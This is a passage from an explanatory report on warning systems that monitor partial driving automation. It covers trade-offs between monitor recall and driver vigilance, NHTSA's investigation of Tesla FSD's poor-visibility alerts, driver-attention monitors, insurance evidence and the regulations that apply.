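The rule can make a monitor look better than it is if the monitor catches the easy cases. Suppose that drivers alone would catch 90% of the failures that the monitor flags but only 65% of those it misses, perhaps because faint paint confuses both the camera and the driver. With a recall of 0.60, drivers alone would still catch 80% of all failures, and b must still stay above 57.5%. But b now starts at 65%, so it can fall by only 7.5 percentage points, instead of 22.5, as the driver becomes less watchful.

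The rule also compares the same set of failures with and without a monitor, but drivers who feel protected may use the automation on harder roads or for longer, and so meet more failures. It also leaves out the annoyance and needless takeovers that false alarms cause.

Suzuki and Yamada (2006), in *Effectiveness of Collision Avoidance Assistance System with Consideration of Driver's Dependence*, made a similar comparison in a driving simulator. They measured when drivers braked with a collision avoidance system that worked and with one that malfunctioned, then combined the drivers' errors with the system's. Drivers came to depend on the system and braked later, but the combined error rate was still lower than without it. This result depends on how reliable that system was, and avoiding collisions is an easier task than recognizing a wrong lane line, which a monitor for automated driving has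 to do.

### Full bars before a failure, and months of driving

Applying the break-even rule mainly requires a good estimate of b, and the best way to get one is to observe a failure that happens while the monitor shows high confidence. Hopkins's bars never showed high confidence during a failure. She recommends that future experiments let reliability rise and fall without a failure each time, which would test false alarms but not false reassurance. A full row of bars may encourage more reliance than a warning light that is off, because it indicates that all is well.

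*Can you rely on me?* addresses a closely related problem in a simulator study with 49 people. The car's prediction of what a pedestrian would do was uncertain, and drivers could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to decide when the car's intended decision appeared with a confidence value. They may have been deferring to the car or just taking time to read the number. Either delay would matter if a driver had only two seconds of warning.

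Drivers will probably rely on the monitor more over time. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives and found that it rose as long as nothing went wrong. Trust fell after a malfunction but recovered as the car kept driving without errors. It did not fall among drivers who had learned beforehand why the system might malfunction. Explaining a monitor's limits in advance is honest and may keep drivers from rejecting it after one mistake, but one missed warning may then do little to make them watch the road again.

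Kraus measured trust, not where drivers looked, and the drives were short. Earlier studies he cites found that trust in adaptive cruise control also grew over the first days and weeks of use. Hopkins's whole experiment took about two and a half hours. Her drivers had just finished their training and were probably looking for the failures they had learned about, so she suggests repeating such work over several weeks.

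## What have such warnings done in cars on the road?

No company appears to have sold an independent supervisor that warns drivers about errors in another maker's automation, and no published study appears to report crash rates for a fleet of cars that had one. Fridman and colleagues ran their supervisor in one demonstration car, and Wang and Zhou tested theirs only on recordings. The evidence from real roads is about monitors that carmakers build into their own products, and it comes mainly from crash investigations and insurance data. Tesla's monitor is the best documented, because the US regulator is investigating crashes in which it gave no useful warning.

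### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as highways and relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software called degradation detection, which should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. This built-in monitor checks only how well the cameras can see, not whether the driving software has made the right decision. At the worn merge on a clear day, it would probably give no warning while the car followed the wrong line.

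NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and had six more incidents to examine.

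NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, so the agency is investigating the monitor as well as the driving. In the crashes it reviewed, degradation detection either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The primary system and its monitor failed together, which is a particular risk when both depend on the same cameras.

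Tesla started work on an update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier alert doesn't guarantee that the driver would have avoided the crash. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and the updated version. In March, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

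Tesla maintains that cameras are enough. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that its camera software became so good that radar only added noise, and that people also drive by sight, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In its document closing the first stage, NHTSA notes that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it does, fog and dust are a different problem, because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

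Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes private messages in which Musk wrote that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did. The "Radar Saves Us" document is an internal Tesla file that NHTSA considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that it contains evidence in favor of radar, but its contents are not public.

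### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Electrek reported the change, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, confirms it. The agency asks why Tesla made the change and whether it studied how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

The letter does not give Tesla's reasons, but the alert may have come on too often. NHTSA separately asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking that goes with them, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. A quiet yellow light may suit an alert that is usually unnecessary, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss it. In Kunze's simulator, drivers looked up much sooner for a light with a vibration than for a purely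 visual display.

Several of the letter's 24 requests concern how well the monitor works. NHTSA wants the numbers of correct alerts, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the software, along with the threshold that triggers an alert. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility after it begins, how long after that the driver gets an alert, and whether the driver can swipe the alert away. For each crash, Tesla has to list the visibility alerts on that drive and the time between the last one and the impact. These answers would be enough to calculate recall, precision and lead time. But the counts may come from Tesla's test data rather than everyday driving, and Tesla can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

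The letter also quotes 15 statements by Tesla and Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions," and NHTSA asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes the whiteout claim has little reason to take a yellow light seriously in fog. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

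Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on false detections and the full list of driver alerts. The answers about the color change and the alert counts were still due in August. By early December, no recall or end to the inquiry had been publicly announced. NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which for this one would mean by September 2027. The agency then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

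In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). If so, drivers have far fewer failures to catch, but the figure doesn't measure how well the warnings work. The update also adds a live picture of the surroundings and of what FSD plans to do, but a vehicle that FSD has not detected in the fog would probably be missing from it.

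### Counting the crashes that did not happen

The nine crashes are good evidence that this kind of warning can fail in ordinary bad weather, but they can't show how often it fails or how many crashes it has prevented. Suppose FSD's cameras had been badly impaired 10,000 times. There would be nine crashes if alerts had led drivers to take over safely in all but nine cases, and also if the alerts had never worked but drivers had noticed the fog themselves in all but nine.

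NHTSA looked for crashes in poor visibility, so its cases exclude drives in which an alert came in time and no crash followed. The agency has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. It could use those figures to calculate a crash rate, but not to determine how much the alerts affected it.

A better test would compare similar drives in similar weather, with and without the alert. When Tesla updates the monitor, it could send the new version to a random half of its cars first and count crashes and emergency maneuvers in both halves for a few months. The maker of an independent supervisor could run a similar test by turning off the warnings in some cars while still recording when they would have appeared. Crashes are rare, so either test would need a large fleet.

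The count of crashes is also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that problems with its data and labeling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. US senators also wrote, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go missing. Even a known crash can be hard to interpret. In its 2024 review of 956 crashes for an investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA set aside 131 as indeterminate. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three deadly crashes from federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them.

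In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse, although the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made visual alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, the agency began to investigate whether the update was enough, after finding crashes in cars that already had it, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Those crashes show that the stronger alerts did not prevent every crash, but the number of crashes could still have fallen substantially.

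### Would an independent monitor have done better?

Tesla's experience is somewhat discouraging for independent monitors. The company has full access to the cameras, the driving software and recordings from a huge fleet, so a lack of information from inside the car can't explain the failures. An outside company would have less information. It would also need to recognize when the car has chosen the wrong lane line in good light, which seems harder than recognizing fog or glare.

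A supervisor's designers would have more freedom to choose its sensors, however. A supervisor with its own radar could detect a stopped vehicle through fog and warn the driver if the car was not slowing down. It would not need data on whether FSD had detected the vehicle. A second camera would help less, though one mounted elsewhere could avoid the condensation that Electrek describes inside Tesla's camera housings.

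An independent maker would also have no reason to protect FSD's reputation when deciding how noticeable to make the alert. But its customers might complain about false alarms or return the device, so it could end up with an unobtrusive yellow light for much the same reasons Tesla may have had.

An independent monitor that relied on cameras would have no more time to warn the driver than the driving system itself. If glare blinds the cameras a second before the car reaches an obstacle, the warning comes too late, because drivers in the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues took about four seconds to resume control.

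### Monitors that watch the driver

The most widely used built-in monitors check the driver instead of the automation. They affect how well warnings about the automation can work, because a visual warning is useless to a driver who is asleep. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but that they had not confirmed this. According to the owner's manual, Tesla's camera-based driver monitoring does not work when the camera is covered or the light is poor. Version 15 works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but is less strict with those who choose the faster driving profiles.

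Other carmakers had similar weaknesses when the IIHS first rated these safeguards in 2024. Only one of 14 systems, from Lexus, was rated "acceptable", and two were rated "marginal", according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). To test the systems, engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face and had the driver look down or take both hands off the wheel. The IIHS found that no system responded properly to every test, though Ford's came close.

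Insurance data are one of the few sources of evidence on what driver warnings do on real roads. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study by its partner organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with automatic emergency braking and a forward collision warning had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars without them. With the largest package of features, the reduction was 39%. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further benefit.

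That is only weak evidence against warnings in general. The attention alert starts working after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so it may have come on too rarely to affect claims. It also may not work where lane markings are unclear. Because the collision warning and automatic emergency braking came together, the study can't be used to separate their effects.

### What the rules require

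UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers Level 2 systems in Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. It requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention, to escalate its warnings if the driver is not, and to inform the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits. The last requirement is the closest to what an independent monitor does, but it does not cover silent failures because it depends on the system detecting its own limits.

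In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators mostly act after problems appear on the road. NHTSA's inquiry into FSD relies on its general power to investigate safety defects. The inquiry can lead to a recall if the agency finds the warnings inadequate, but only after people have driven with them for years.

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on July 30, 2026, effective July 2027. Digital Trends reports that it covers how the car interacts with the driver and responds to hazards, and that it calls for confirmatory tests by outside organizations. Because the standard starts at Level 3, it does not specify what a Level 2 car must tell its driver. The outside tests can find a weakness before the car goes on sale, whereas an independent monitor would have to catch an error as it happens. None of these rules appears to require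 such a monitor in the car.

### Does partial automation itself prevent crashes?

A supervisor would be less valuable if partial automation, with a person watching it, were already much safer than ordinary driving, because fewer crashes would be left to prevent. So far, the insurance evidence gives little sign of a large safety benefit. IIHS (2024) summarizes two studies of BMW and Nissan cars in which partial automation had no clear benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. The institute's president compared partial automation to convenience features such as power windows and heated seats.

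HLDI found 8% fewer property damage claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Results for BMW's system were similar. But the claims data do not show whether the automation was on, and they include many parking-lot collisions that the automation could not have prevented.

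Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states to count only the types of crashes that partial automation might prevent. The results initially looked encouraging. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with a collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer.

However, the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. Below 37 mph, it keeps the car centered in its lane only when it has another vehicle to follow. Cicchino found that the differences were greatest in the dark, and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, which may account for some of the improvement. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

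These cars were five to 11 years old when the IIHS published its summary, and current systems are much more capable. Tesla has claimed that FSD is seven or ten times safer than a human driver. In 2026, lawmakers asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked those claims independently, according to the Office of Senator Markey. They also asked about Tesla's use of a five-second window after disengagement, which affects which crashes count against the automation.

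A study of independent supervisors could easily have the same problem as the Nissan figures. People who pay for an extra device to check their car's automation are probably more careful than average and might also drive newer cars with better brakes and headlights, so fewer crashes among them would not show that the warnings worked. Researchers would need to assign the warnings at random, or at least compare the same drivers with the warnings on and off, and record when the automation was driving.
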